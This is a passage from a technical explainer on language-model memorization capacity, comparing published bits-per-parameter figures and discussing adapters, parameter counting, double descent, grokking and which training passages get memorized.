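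This seems to conflict with the biography models that had no MLPs and still reached 2 bits per parameter. But those models could train all of their weights, including the embedding table, and they needed the full 1,000 exposures to catch up. Longer training also narrows the gap between adapters. The MLP adapter stored 1.9 times as much as the attention adapter after 16,000 steps, 1.7 times after 64,000 and 1.5 times after 256,000, and the attention adapter was still improving faster at the end. The Qwen comparison stopped at 16,000 steps, and its attention adapter was so sensitive to the learning rate that it stored nothing when the rate was tripled. Attention adapters are certainly harder to fill, but it's less clear how much smaller their final capacity is.

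### Adapters on a random model

An adapter's capacity might also depend on what the frozen model has learned. To test this, Tan and colleagues attached the same rank-16 adapter to a copy of the small model with random weights. The adapter stored 0.71 bits per parameter, compared with 2.80 on the model trained on Wikipedia. This could mean that an adapter needs the features a model learns from real text.

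The actual cause was the small scale of the random model's output scores. A transformer scores every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores to probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum. In the random model, no token could score higher than about 3.8, while the other 2,047 stayed near zero. Since e^3.8 is about 45, the favored token could get a probability of at most 45 / (45 + 2,047), or about 2%. Its codelength could therefore fall only from 11 bits to about 5.5, however well the adapter had learned the sequence. In the model trained on Wikipedia, scores could reach about 27.

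Tan and colleagues then added a single trainable number that multiplied all the scores. With this change, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter on the random model, slightly more than the 2.96 on the Wikipedia model.

With 2,048 training sequences, saving 5.5 bits on every token would have amounted to about 3.6 bits per parameter, so the 2% ceiling alone doesn't explain the low first measurement. But to get close to that ceiling, the adapter had to match the model's internal state almost exactly to the right token at every position. With larger scores a rough match is enough, which is probably why one extra number made such a difference.

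The other adapters in the table also stored more on the random model once the scores could grow. Most gained 2% to 7%, and the one on attention gained 31%. Training on real text therefore creates no additional room for random sequences. It may even slightly hinder storing them, because the adapter first has to override the model's high-confidence predictions about ordinary text. The result could well differ for real text, since a model already trained on the language needs to store much less about each new passage.

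### Capacity and ordinary fine-tuning

Tan and colleagues estimate that a rank-16 adapter for a model with 7 billion parameters has about 40 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, the adapter could hold 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes of incompressible data. That is less than 1% of what the full model could store, but it's enough for many names, addresses or passwords.

Ordinary fine-tuning may use very little of this capacity. In another experiment, an adapter with 2.2 million parameters was trained on 2,000 addition problems, most of which the underlying model could already solve. At 2 bits per parameter, the adapter could hold over 4 million bits. After training directly on the correct answers, it held only about 193 bits specific to those problems. With GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards the model for producing correct answers itself, it held about 57. A model that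 can add can easily predict sums, so there was little to store. When the training data contained planted secrets that the model couldn't predict using any skill, training on the answers stored most of the secrets' bits.

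## Why published figures differ, and how to judge one

The two best-known figures, 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter, both come from GPT-2-style transformers trained from random weights, and both measure how much training shortens the data's codelength. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* accordingly describes 3.6 as a refinement of 2. But the two experiments differ in most other respects, so the later figure doesn't replace the earlier one.

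| | 2-bit figure | 3.6-bit figure |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Facts about invented people, in changing sentences | Sequences of 64 random tokens, repeated unchanged |
| Tokens counted | Names and attribute values | All tokens |
| Repetitions | 1,000 per fact | About 57,000 per sequence, for a 6.86-million-parameter model at capacity |
| Parameters counted | All except embedding rows for unused tokens | All |
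| Number format in training | 16-bit | 16-bit |
| Largest model | 0.5 billion parameters | 20 million parameters |

The apparent difference in model size probably matters little, because the evidence that biography models can't exceed about 2 bits per parameter comes from models with fewer than about 24 million parameters, close to the range that Morris and colleagues used. The number format doesn't matter either. The two groups trained in different 16-bit formats, but Allen-Zhu and Li got nearly identical results when they tried the other group's format.

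### How to count parameters

The counting convention can greatly change the measured bits per parameter. The table below lists two GPT-2 models that store exactly 2 bits per parameter by Allen-Zhu and Li's count and shows the equivalent figures under two other conventions.

| Parameters counted | GPT-2 small (12 layers, width 768) | Small model (4 layers, width 128) |
|---|---|---|
| Layers only | 85 million: 2.1 bits | 0.79 million: 3.1 bits |
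| Layers and embedding rows for used tokens | 88 million: 2.0 bits | 1.2 million: 2.0 bits |
| Layers and the whole embedding table | 124 million: 1.4 bits | 7.2 million: 0.33 bits |

For the small model, the highest and lowest readings differ by a factor of nine, although the stored information is the same. Leaving out unused rows is reasonable in an experiment, because those rows can't help predict anything in the biographies. The full count is right for a model trained on ordinary text, because it uses nearly its whole vocabulary.

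Leaving unused embedding rows out of the parameter count raises the biography figure, so this convention can't explain why that figure is lower. Counting every row would widen the gap, since the data in the random-sequence experiments use all 2,048 tokens and leave no rows unused.

### Longer training

Longer training is a more plausible explanation, because the random sequences appeared far more often than the facts did. But when Tan and colleagues trained all the weights of their small model, they reached 3.04 bits per parameter after only 16,000 steps. Judging by the dataset sizes they describe, each sequence had appeared fewer than 400 times by then. The biography models needed 1,000 exposures and at least 140,000 steps to reach 2 bits per parameter.

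More repetition raises the figure for random sequences, and Tan and colleagues measured another 30% increase by 256,000 steps. Repetition seems to help less with facts, since Basareh and colleagues found little more than 2 bits per parameter even with up to 40,000 exposures. But their test was stricter, because they looked for the smallest model that learned every fact, whereas a peak reading can come from a model that still makes errors.

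### Which tokens count, and whether the text changes

The synthetic-fact method doesn't count the words of the sentence templates, so a model could store information that the score leaves out. The main biography dataset contains little such information. Its wording changes at every exposure, so besides the facts, a model can learn only the templates and the lists of names and attribute values, about 3,000 strings in total. Even at 100 bits each, these would take up only 0.01 bits per parameter in a model with 30 million parameters.

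The uncounted wording could matter much more when each person has a single fixed biography. In a dataset of a million people, that wording adds about 43 bits per person to the 55 bits of facts. If a model measured at 2 bits per parameter stored both equally well, it would actually hold about 3.6 bits per parameter.

The match with the random-sequence figure may be a coincidence, since nobody has published a score for the template words. But it suggests that text which never changes might take fewer parameters to store, because each token always follows the same tokens. When the wording and sentence order of the biographies vary, the model has to produce an employer's name after many different sentences, with only the person's name as a reliable cue.

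One of Allen-Zhu and Li's results counts against this idea. Their abstract datasets included values with up to 50 pieces. At 10 bits per piece, a 50-piece value is a 500-bit string that always appears in the same order, much like a random sequence. If fixed order were enough to reach 3.6 bits per parameter, models trained on these data should have reached it, yet Allen-Zhu and Li report the same limits as for the biographies. The obvious next experiment is to train the same network, with the same settings, on both kinds of data, which none of the studies described here did.

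### Two scores for the same models

*Linger and Lose* (2026), a study of how models with very low-precision weights lose facts, comes closest to a direct test. It applies two scores to the same trained models. One counts only the invented people's attributes. The other, adapted from Morris and colleagues, includes all the tokens and compares the codelengths for people in the training data with those for people outside it.

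The published figures differ by a factor of 1.8, and changing the scoring method alone can produce a gap that large. For models with 16-bit weights, the all-token score was 1.55 to 2.13 times the fact score. The all-token score was 3.0 to 3.3 bits per parameter for models with 10 and 25 million parameters, and 2.5 to 2.7 for models with 50 million.

It's less clear what the additional bits are. Knowledge of grammar and templates helps equally with both groups of people, so it cancels out. *Linger and Lose* therefore attributes the excess to information about individuals that the six scored attributes don't cover. It leaves open which score better captures factual knowledge, because nobody has broken the total down by token.

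Overconfidence could also inflate the estimate. Suppose the model predicts the birth city of someone absent from its training data and assigns the correct city, one of 200, a probability of 1 in 4,000. The codelength is then 12 bits, whereas equal probabilities for all 200 cities would give only 7.6. The comparison adds the extra 4.4 bits to the storage credited for people in the training data. The original random-sequence method avoids this problem because it compares with a fixed 704 bits.

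So the choice of score probably explains much of the gap, and the kind of text may explain some of the rest. Until someone measures the two effects separately, 2 bits per parameter is the better figure for facts that a model must recall from a name, and 3.6 is better for exact text.

### The 2-bit figure did not come from quantization

Allen-Zhu and Li calculated the 2-bit figure as a lower bound from the losses on names and values. They rounded (quantized) the weights only afterwards, to see how much of the knowledge survived. The figure is often wrongly described as an estimate made via quantization, including in the June 2025 text by Morris and colleagues.

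An estimate based on quantization, which looks for the fewest bits per weight that leave the facts intact, would also have given a different number. In these models 8 bits were enough and 4 were not, so the estimate would be above 4. It would be an upper bound on capacity because it includes any wasted space in the weights, whereas a loss-based estimate gives a lower bound. The confusion may come from the 2024 abstract, which mentions 2 bits per parameter and 8-bit quantization in the same sentence.

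### The 0.785-bit measurement

Song and Ye based their much lower figure on 96 training runs in which small transformers learned random labels. They did one run for each combination of six widths, eight dataset sizes and two random seeds. For each width, they took the largest total from each seed and averaged the two. A straight line fitted to the six averages against parameter count has a slope of 0.785 bits per parameter.

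The averages lie almost exactly on the line, and resampling the widths and seeds gave a 95% interval of 0.766 to 0.825. The close fit and narrow interval make the figure look more certain than it is. A line forced through zero has a slope of 0.830, which is outside the interval, so the choice of line affects the slope more than random variation does. Song and Ye also point out that the interval doesn't cover other optimizers or larger widths.

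Song and Ye's strong weight decay probably reduced how much their models stored. At their learning rate, the decay alone would halve every weight in about 700 steps, compared with about 35,000 steps for the strongest combination of learning rate and weight decay in Allen-Zhu and Li's main GPT-2 runs. Song and Ye also ended a run once the training loss had not improved for 100 epochs, which is only 200 steps on the smallest dataset and 1,900 on the largest. This rule could have stopped a model that was still learning slowly.

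Song and Ye report that a programming error had also disabled the component that encodes token positions. This probably did little harm in the capacity test, because nearly all the random inputs differ even if token order is ignored.

Song and Ye needed the number mainly as a common scale for comparing how quickly models of different sizes memorize. They describe each maximum as a value that training achieved, "not an architecture-wide capacity upper bound". Their figure of 0.785 bits per parameter therefore does not establish a limit on what small transformers, or transformers that predict labels, can store.

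### Lower bounds and the claim that models "can only" store 2 bits

All these figures are lower bounds, because better training might store more in the same network and the weights may contain information that the score doesn't measure. For example, Tan and colleagues measured 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, which would have been 30% too low as an upper limit.

The only firm upper limit in these experiments comes from the number format, since 16-bit weights can store at most 16 bits per parameter. The architecture's true capacity could be anywhere between the highest measurement and that limit.

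Allen-Zhu and Li go further in their 2024 abstract, writing that language models "can and only can store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter". The claim that models can store 2 bits is well supported. Their evidence for the limit is that none of their models exceeded 2.3 bits, in experiments that all used the AdamW optimizer. This is good evidence about transformers trained in the usual way on facts of this kind. Basareh and colleagues interpret the published figures in a similarly limited way, as measurements at particular dataset sizes.

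The claim is wrong as a general limit on what weights can hold, because GPT-2-style models store about 3.5 bits of random tokens per parameter. This capacity could hold knowledge too, since the facts about a person could be written in a code that looks exactly like random tokens. A full name takes 27 bits and the attributes take 48, so the records of nine people would fit into one 64-token sequence. The 6.86-million-parameter model had room for about 35,700 such sequences, or 321,000 people. Allen-Zhu and Li's formula doesn't count information about the order in which people appear, but even without it the model would hold about 2.6 bits of facts per parameter.

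Such a model would be nearly useless for answering questions, because it could find a person only by reciting the sequence from the beginning. So the 2-bit limit, if it is one, applies to facts a model can retrieve by name from varied text, not to all factual information.

### What the memorization theorems count

Mathematical results on how many examples a transformer can memorize may not settle which published figure is right. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) summarizes several of them. In the best known, Kajitsuka and Sato proved that a transformer can give the correct next token for N different sequences with on the order of √N parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, and that it can't do so with substantially fewer. The result assumes that the vectors representing different tokens are not too close together.

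For a million sequences, √N is only 1,000, but at the measured capacities a model would probably need millions of parameters. A million next tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 carry 11 million bits, which would take about 3 million parameters at 3.6 bits each or 5.5 million at 2 bits each.

The results are compatible because the theorem doesn't fix the precision of the weights. If 1,000 parameters hold 11 million bits, each must hold 11,000 bits on average. A mathematical construction can encode that much information in the digits of a single number, but no practical number format can store that many digits, and gradient descent couldn't set them.

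With fixed precision, the required number of parameters again grows in proportion to N. *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (2025) proves this by counting. If each of P parameters can take at most 10^(2q) values, where q describes the precision, there are at most P³ × 10^(2qP) different transformers. (The factor P³ covers the possible choices of width, depth and number of attention heads.) N sentences with T possible labels each can be labeled in T^N ways, and every labeling needs its own transformer. It follows that at least one labeling requires

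P ≥ N × ln T / (6q).

The bound holds whether or not the model can write out intermediate steps before it answers. For q = 3, the smallest value the proof allows, each parameter can take a million values, so it can hold at most about 20 bits. This ceiling is of the same kind as the 16-bit limit and is just as far above the measurements.

In another result in the summary, the number of parameters grows with N times the vocabulary size. For a million sequences and a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, this comes to about 2 billion before any constant factor. The requirement is presumably so high because the model must match a separate probability for every token in the vocabulary, not just predict the right one.

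These theorems don't yield 2 or 3.6 bits per parameter, because they leave out constant factors and concern whether suitable weights exist, not whether training finds them. Cover could calculate an exact constant for the perceptron because a single layer of weights is simple enough that he could count every labeling it can produce. Nobody seems to have calculated such a constant for a trained transformer.

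### Diagnosing a reading of 1.1 bits per parameter

Suppose a model with 100 million parameters, trained on invented biographies, is measured at 1.1 bits per parameter. It has apparently stored 110 million bits, about half the expected amount. The checks below start with those that need no further training.

1. **Units.** Training software usually reports loss in nats, which are based on the natural logarithm. One nat is 1.44 bits. If the whole calculation was in nats, the true reading is 1.6 bits. If someone subtracted a loss in nats from an entropy in bits, the model has stored less than 1.1.

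2. **Parameter count.** With a width of 768 and GPT-2's full vocabulary, about 36 million of the 100 million parameters are embedding rows that the biographies never use. Leaving them out raises the reading to 1.7, which explains most of the shortfall. For a mixture-of-experts model, the expected value is about 1.5 bits per total parameter.

3. **Information in the data.** Biographies of 2 million people contain only 108 million bits, so no model of this size could score above 1.1 on them. In that case the model has learned practically everything and its capacity remains untested. About 6 million people would supply 3 bits per parameter. If the data already contained that much, the shortfall is real.

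4. **Rounded weights.** If someone rounded the weights to 4 bits before scoring, the original weights should be scored instead. A reading near 2 would put the blame on the rounding.

5. **Confident errors.** Because confident wrong answers cancel stored facts in the total, one can recompute the sum with every negative contribution set to zero. If the reading rises sharply, the model holds more than the first score suggested. This correction also gives some credit for lucky guesses, up to half a bit per attribute, so it needs a comparison with people the model has never seen.

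6. **Exposures.** A reading of 1.1 is typical of models that have seen each fact about 100 times. If a new run with three times as many exposures raises the total substantially, the model was undertrained, and exposures should increase further until the gain becomes small.

7. **Training settings.** If more exposures don't help, the next runs should try several learning rates, weaker weight decay and no dropout. An improvement means that the settings, not the size of the network, limited storage.

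8. **Other text.** If the biographies were mixed with other material, the model should be retrained on the biographies alone, with the same number of exposures per fact. A higher reading means that the other text had slowed the learning of facts or competed with them for capacity.

If the result is still 1.1 bits per parameter, the next step is to train a standard GPT-2 model of the same size on the same data and score it with the same code. If GPT-2 reaches 2 bits, the first model's architecture is probably the cause. If GPT-2 also gets 1.1, the most likely cause is an error in the data or the scoring code, because GPT-2 has reached 2 bits in every comparable experiment with enough exposures.

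## What happens when real text exceeds a model's capacity

Nobody knows how many bits of information ordinary text contains, unlike random sequences or invented facts, and much of what a model learns from one text also helps it predict others. Morris and colleagues therefore divide the information a model holds about its training data into unintended memorization, which is information about particular training examples, and generalization, which is information about the process that generates the data. They then trained models on increasing amounts of web text to see what happens when the text contains more information than the weights can hold.

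### Measuring unintended memorization

The method compares the trained model with a reference model, which stands in for the true distribution of the text. Morris and colleagues compute the codelength of a training passage under both models and count only the bits that the trained model saves:

unintended memorization = Lref − min(Lref, Ltrained).

Suppose the reference model needs 200 bits for a passage. A trained model that needs 150 has memorized 50 bits of it, and one that needs 230 has memorized none. The formula takes the minimum because someone who had both models would write the passage down with whichever needs fewer bits. (Saying which one they used would take one more bit, which the formula ignores.)

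The rest of the trained model's information about the passage counts as generalization. If an untrained model needs 704 bits to encode the passage, as it does for a random sequence, then the model that needs 150 bits saves 554, of which 50 are unintended memorization and 504 are generalization. The model that needs 230 bits saves 474, all of them generalization. For random sequences, the true distribution is the reference, so every bit saved is unintended memorization.

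Adding up the scores of all passages gives a total for the dataset. In theory, this total can fall short of what the model holds about the dataset as a whole but can't exceed it, as Morris and colleagues prove for independent examples. It falls short, for example, if a model stores only whether two coin tosses matched, because the model then holds one bit about the pair but nothing about either toss alone.

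The total can also be too high, because no passage can count for less than zero bits. Two models that predict text equally well on average still differ on individual passages. If these differences follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 bits, counting only the passages on which the trained model does better adds 4 bits per passage, averaged over all passages, even if the model has memorized nothing. Over 100,000 passages, that adds 400,000 bits, about a tenth of the capacity of a model with a million parameters. Scoring unseen passages the same way would show how large the error is, but Morris and colleagues don't describe such a check.

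### How the choice of reference changes the result

Morris and colleagues used two references for text. One has as many parameters as the trained model but learned from the entire dataset. The other, which they call an oracle, is whichever model predicts the evaluation text best, and it may be much larger. Suppose the same-size reference needs 200 bits for a passage and the oracle 170:

| Trained model needs | Memorized, same-size reference | Memorized, oracle |
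|---|---|---|
| 150 bits | 50 bits | 20 bits |
| 180 bits | 20 bits | 0 bits |
| 230 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The oracle can predict more of the passage from general knowledge than the same-size reference can, so less of the passage counts as memorized. The same-size reference measures what a model has learned about its own training passages beyond what a model of that size learns from much more text. The oracle is closer to the true distribution, so it is better for judging whether a passage was predictable at all. With a weak reference, ordinary knowledge of language would count as memorization.

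Both reference models can also make memorization look too low. Their larger training dataset includes the passages under test, so they may have memorized parts of those passages too. This effect is probably small for a reference model trained on far more text than it can store.

The same-size reference has a more serious problem when the trained model's dataset grows to the full size, because the two models then have the same number of parameters and the same training data. If they are the same model, every passage scores zero, however much the model has memorized. Using the oracle as the reference avoids this for smaller models, but it can also hide memorization. If a small model saves 50 bits on a passage by memorizing it but loses 60 because its general knowledge is worse than the oracle's, the passage still scores zero.

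### The FineWeb experiment

The text came from FineWeb, a public collection of deduplicated web pages. Morris and colleagues cut it into passages of 64 tokens and removed duplicates again, because 1 to 2% of the shortened passages were identical to others. They then repeated the random-sequence experiment with these passages. If they kept the million steps and the batches of 2,048, each passage in a dataset of 100,000 appeared about 20,000 times during training.

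On small datasets, all models with enough capacity memorized about the same amount. As the datasets grew, the total amount memorized rose and then leveled off near the models' capacity measured on random tokens. On this plateau, the number of bits memorized per passage fell in proportion to the number of passages added. With still larger datasets, the total fell. The loss on unseen text began to improve only when a model had reached its capacity, at roughly 100,000 passages, depending on its size.

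That number is plausible because the 6.86-million-parameter model could store 25.1 million bits, which is enough for about 125,000 passages at 200 bits each.

The plateau suggests that capacity measured on random tokens also applies to real text, which is useful because the method would otherwise describe only artificial data. Morris and colleagues plot the plateau but don't list the values for text, so it's unclear how closely the capacities for text and random tokens agree.

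The fall in the total is less certain, because it comes partly from the choice of reference. A smaller gap between the losses on training and unseen text wouldn't show that the total fell, because the total stays the same if the gap shrinks from 100 bits per passage to 1 while the dataset grows a hundredfold. Multiplying the gap by the number of passages would give a total that doesn't depend on any reference. This would work only for datasets well above the model's capacity, because closer to capacity the model makes overconfident predictions about unseen text, which widen the gap.

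### The link to double descent

Morris and colleagues found that as a text dataset approached a model's capacity, the model got worse at predicting unseen passages. Once the dataset exceeded that capacity, the predictions improved rapidly. This pattern is called double descent. Researchers usually study it by keeping the dataset fixed and enlarging the model. Test error falls, rises to a peak when the model is just large enough to fit the training data, and then falls again.

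The effect is older than deep learning. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it back about three decades to the physicist Manfred Opper and notes that it also occurs in linear models. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) showed it in a variety of modern networks, both as the model grows and as training continues. They defined effective model complexity as roughly the number of examples a given training procedure can fit, and conjectured that the peak occurs where this number is close to the dataset's size. More data can therefore make a model worse. The abstract of the journal version, *Deep double descent*, mentions cases in which even four times as many training examples hurt performance.

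Linear regression shows why. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) keeps the number of weights d fixed and increases the number of examples n, just as the FineWeb experiment keeps the model fixed and adds text. Suppose the inputs are normally distributed and the targets contain random noise with a variance of 1. When several sets of weights fit the data perfectly, the procedure picks the smallest weights. A standard calculation shows that fitting the noise then adds the following amount to the test error:

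n / (d − n − 1) for n below d − 1, and d / (n − d − 1) for n above d + 1.

With 100 weights, the test error caused by noise rises from about 1 with 50 examples to 10 with 90 and 98 with 98, then falls to 11 with 110 and 1 with 200. Near 100 examples, there is almost no freedom in choosing the weights, so they take extreme values to fit the noise. With many more examples than weights, the noise averages out.

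Morris and colleagues improve on the earlier work by measuring both the dataset's information and the model's capacity in bits. They estimate the information from the reference model's codelengths and the capacity from the random-sequence experiments. In their plots, double descent begins when the dataset contains about as many bits as the model can store.

### Does a full model have to share information?

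Morris and colleagues suggest that the improvement occurs because a model that can no longer memorize each passage separately has to share information between passages to save capacity, which leads to generalization. For example, a model could store the spelling of a common phrase once instead of once for every passage that contains it.

The researchers offer one theory, that when the data exceed a model's capacity, the model shifts from storing separate passages to storing shared patterns. The experiment doesn't test this directly. They observed that the loss on unseen text improves when the data exceed capacity, and that the point at which this happens depends on the size of the model. The dependence on size is good evidence that capacity matters, since the amount of text alone would affect all models equally, but it doesn't show that the kind of information stored has changed.

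They also report double descent on random sequences, which shows that the loss can peak even when the sequences have no common patterns. The loss on unseen sequences can rise above 704 bits when a model makes confident wrong predictions, and it can then only fall back toward 704. On random data, the improvement therefore means that the model has become less confident, not that it has learned a rule.

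In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) measured how large this effect can be in image classification. They trained networks of different widths to sort pictures into ten classes after replacing all the labels with random ones. The best possible prediction gives every class equal probability, for a loss of log2 10 = 3.32 bits per picture. Near the peak in loss, ordinary networks averaged 12.5 bits. They also used a noisy training procedure to sample many settings of the weights that fit the data, and averaged the predicted probabilities. The loss of these averaged predictions was only 3.32 bits. When only a fifth of the labels were random, individual networks again showed a clear peak in loss, but the averaged predictions did not.

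Much of the peak therefore seems to come from relying on a single overconfident network. Cheng and Spiegel vary the size of the model rather than the dataset, and they think the general cause of double descent is still poorly understood. But their method of averaging networks could be applied to text. If averaging many language models removed the peak, overconfidence would explain the rise in loss, and any improvement left in the averaged predictions would be a better measure of generalization. Averaging a handful of models might not be enough, since some of the rise remained after averaging 16 ordinary image networks trained with random labels.

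The need to save space also can't explain why test error falls again when researchers enlarge the model but keep the dataset the same. The larger model has more than enough room to memorize everything, yet it generalizes better than one that barely fits the data. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* suggests that larger models find solutions that are easier to compress, even though nothing forces them to. On text, the loss on unseen passages eventually improves much more than reduced overconfidence could explain, so models trained on large datasets do learn shared patterns. The FineWeb experiment doesn't establish whether a lack of space causes this, because larger datasets both left less room per passage and provided more evidence about English.

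### Why "grokking" was the wrong word

In the 2025 abstract of *How much can language models memorize?*, Morris and colleagues wrote that "grokking" begins when a model's capacity fills. They dropped the word from the ICML 2026 abstract but kept the rest of the claim. Power and colleagues introduced the term in 2022 for a delay they saw in small transformers learning arithmetic, which answered the training problems correctly long before they could solve new ones.

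Grokking therefore happens during a single training run, after the model has fitted its data. The FineWeb result comes from comparing separate models at the end of training, and the models that generalize are those whose datasets were too large to memorize. To show grokking, Morris and colleagues would have needed a model that first memorized its passages and later, on the same dataset, began to predict unseen ones. They may have confused grokking with double descent, since their list of limitations mentions a new perspective on grokking but cites the double-descent paper by Nakkiran and colleagues.

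Dropping the word "grokking" was a substantive correction, because grokking and generalization in a model that has reached capacity need different explanations. A model that groks already has enough capacity to store its training data, so a lack of capacity can't be what makes it generalize.

### Small models that generalize at once

Song and Ye directly tested how capacity relates to grokking. They trained transformers on division modulo a prime number p, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after p − 1. Modulo 7, for instance, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves 3 after subtracting 7. The models trained on a random half of the p(p−1) possible problems and were tested on the other half, which they could solve only by learning the rule.

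For p = 113, the number of parameters needed to memorize the training answers works out as follows:

- There are 113 × 112 = 12,656 problems, and half of them, 6,328, are in the training set.
- The vocabulary has 115 tokens (113 numbers and two symbols), so an arbitrary answer carries log2 115 = 6.85 bits.
- The answers contain 6,328 × 6.85, or about 43,300 bits.
- At the 0.785 bits per parameter that Song and Ye measured for these models, this requires about 55,000 parameters.

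If lack of space caused generalization, models below 55,000 parameters should have learned the rule, and larger ones should have memorized the answers first. Models slightly below this size did solve nearly all the problems, old and new, so the rule must take less space than the list of answers. But models somewhat above it also learned the rule without delay, although they had room for the whole list. At about 138,000 parameters, all ten training runs fitted the training problems first and generalized later.

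Song and Ye attribute this to how quickly a model memorizes compared with how quickly it learns the rule. They measured how many epochs a model needs to memorize the same number of random answers, and how many it needs to solve unseen division problems. As the model grows, memorizing speeds up more than learning the rule does. A small model therefore learns the rule first, while a large one memorizes the answers first and learns the rule later, which is called grokking. Earlier work suggests that the large model goes on to learn the rule because weight decay favors small weights, and the rule needs smaller weights than memorized answers do.

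Over the sizes for which they could measure it, memorization time depended mainly on the fraction f of the model's estimated capacity that the data would fill:

epochs to memorize ≈ 12.1 × exp(11.1 × f).

For the 43,300 bits of the p = 113 dataset, this gives:

| Parameters | Capacity filled | Epochs to memorize |
|---|---|---|
| 552,000 | 10% | 37 |
| 184,000 | 30% | 340 |
| 110,000 | 50% | 3,100 |

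The last value is probably too low, because the fit leaves out runs that hadn't finished within 5,000 epochs. In two longer runs at 49% of capacity, memorization took more than 10,000 epochs. Slightly smaller models still hadn't finished after 30,000. So a model can have enough capacity for a dataset and still not memorize it in a reasonable training time.

### How well the race predicts grokking

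For each of ten primes from 97 to 139, Song and Ye found the model size at which memorizing becomes faster than learning the rule (the crossing point) and the smallest size at which all ten runs grokked. The two sizes rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.988, but grokking typically began at a size about 32% below the crossing point. The crossing point still predicted the onset better than the capacity calculation did.

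This is strong evidence of an association, but the two measurements aren't fully independent, because the time to learn the rule and the delay before generalization both come from the same record of accuracy on unseen problems. Song and Ye also found that the offset changes with the training settings. When they varied the network's depth, they could identify both sizes in only 2 of 25 cases.

Their definition of grokking is also broad, since a delay of a single epoch counts. At about 138,000 parameters and p = 113, the shortest of the ten delays was 2 epochs. They also measured accuracy on the training problems during each epoch with dropout on, but accuracy on unseen problems after the epoch with dropout off. Measuring memorization of random answers with dropout off made it appear 2 to 14 times faster, especially in narrow models. Some small models that seemed to generalize without a delay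 may therefore have fitted their training problems earlier than the scores showed.

The account also predicts that memorizing should never beat learning the rule for large enough primes, because the number of answers to memorize grows roughly with the square of p while the rule stays the same. The fitted formulas put the limit at about 168. The actual limit was less sharp. Song and Ye found five cases of consistent grokking among the primes 173, 181 and 191, but for 193, 197 and 199, no model size they tested grokked in all ten runs.

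Grokking did not disappear entirely. For 199, 30 of 190 runs still showed a delay, and one model size would have counted as grokking consistently based on the first five runs alone. More convincingly, grokking returned at p = 197 when the models trained on fewer problems. It began at about 760,000 parameters with 40% of the problems and at about 107,000 with 25%. The race predicts this because fewer answers take less time to memorize.

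### Other tests of delayed generalization

Continued training doesn't always lead to grokking. *Too Big to Think* (2025) describes a transformer with 10.6 million parameters that trained on addition and subtraction for 1.5 million steps. It reached about 98% accuracy on problems like those in its training data but stayed at 0% on a held-out type of problem. This is only one configuration, so it shows only that a model can go a very long time without moving past memorization.

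In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for the effect in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts language model with 7 billion parameters that trained on nearly all its text only once. They examined ten versions of the model saved at equal intervals during pretraining. They found no point at which the model had memorized most of its data and then began to generalize. Instead, they report "local" grokking, in which the loss on a group of training texts stops improving before performance on related test questions rises.

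Li and colleagues' evidence doesn't establish grokking in the usual sense. They count a text as memorized once its loss is low and stable, which can happen before the model has trained on that text. A predictable sentence would meet this condition, even though a comparison with a reference model would show no unintended memorization. They also grouped the test questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, so a jump in accuracy at that time is partly a result of the grouping. The study does show that a model's abilities can keep improving after its loss on some texts has leveled off.

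*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that diffusion language models, which fill in masked characters instead of always predicting the next one, learned to predict unseen Wikipedia text before they began to reproduce training text. The loss on unseen text rose sharply when copying began. The number of training steps before copying grew in proportion to the size of the dataset, so with a fixed batch size, copying began after a roughly constant number of passes through the data.

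### What this means for large-scale pretraining

The model mentioned at the beginning, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, has about 1,900 tokens per parameter. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store only about 0.002 bits per token. If the FineWeb results carry over, its training data far exceeds what is needed to fill its capacity, and nearly all the information it stores about an average passage should be general knowledge. Rare or frequently repeated passages can be exceptions.

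The peak probably has little practical importance for pretraining. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size, possibly because of how the models are trained. Another reason is that models trained in a single pass over the data see each passage only once, so they can't lower their loss on it by having memorized it earlier. The small models in the FineWeb experiment saw the same passages many times, so they could memorize them before generalizing.

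For the same reason, the experiment can't show that large models fill up with memorized text before they learn general patterns. In a single pass, a model could learn common patterns from the start and add details about individual passages as it goes. Researchers could test this by saving a model at many points during one pass over deduplicated text and comparing its codelengths for passages it saw recently, saw long ago and never saw.

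Modular division is even less like pretraining, because one exact rule covers every problem and the models see the same problems for up to thousands of epochs. Language combines many rules of varying reliability with facts that follow from no rule, so the formulas for memorization time and the limit near p = 168 don't apply to language. The finding that training time matters as well as capacity may still carry over. A model can generalize while it still has room to memorize, so a large model that generalizes well hasn't necessarily filled its capacity.

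## Which training examples are memorized and can be recovered

A model at capacity stores only a few bits per training passage on average, but it stores more about some passages than others. If a model with room for 25 bits about each of a million passages used all its capacity on a tenth of them, it would have 250 bits for each, which could be enough to store a 64-token piece of web text completely. For someone whose address or novel is in the training data, the average matters much less than whether the model has stored that text.

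### Passages with rare tokens

Morris and colleagues trained a model with 20 million parameters on more FineWeb text than it could hold. For each passage, they compared unintended memorization, the bits saved relative to a reference model, with the rarity of the passage's tokens. They measured rarity with TF-IDF, a score from search technology that is high for words found in few documents.

Passages with rarer tokens were memorized more. Seventeen of the twenty passages with the most memorized bits contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. The passage with the rarest tokens, a string of Japanese, had the third-highest memorization in the dataset, and the model could reproduce all of it from a single token.

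The paper gives this dataset's size as 260,000 passages in the text but 65,536 in a caption. The larger number is more plausible, because 65,536 passages couldn't have exceeded the model's capacity. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could hold 72 million bits, or about 1,100 per passage, and even a passage of 64 random tokens from GPT-2's full vocabulary carries only about 1,000 bits.

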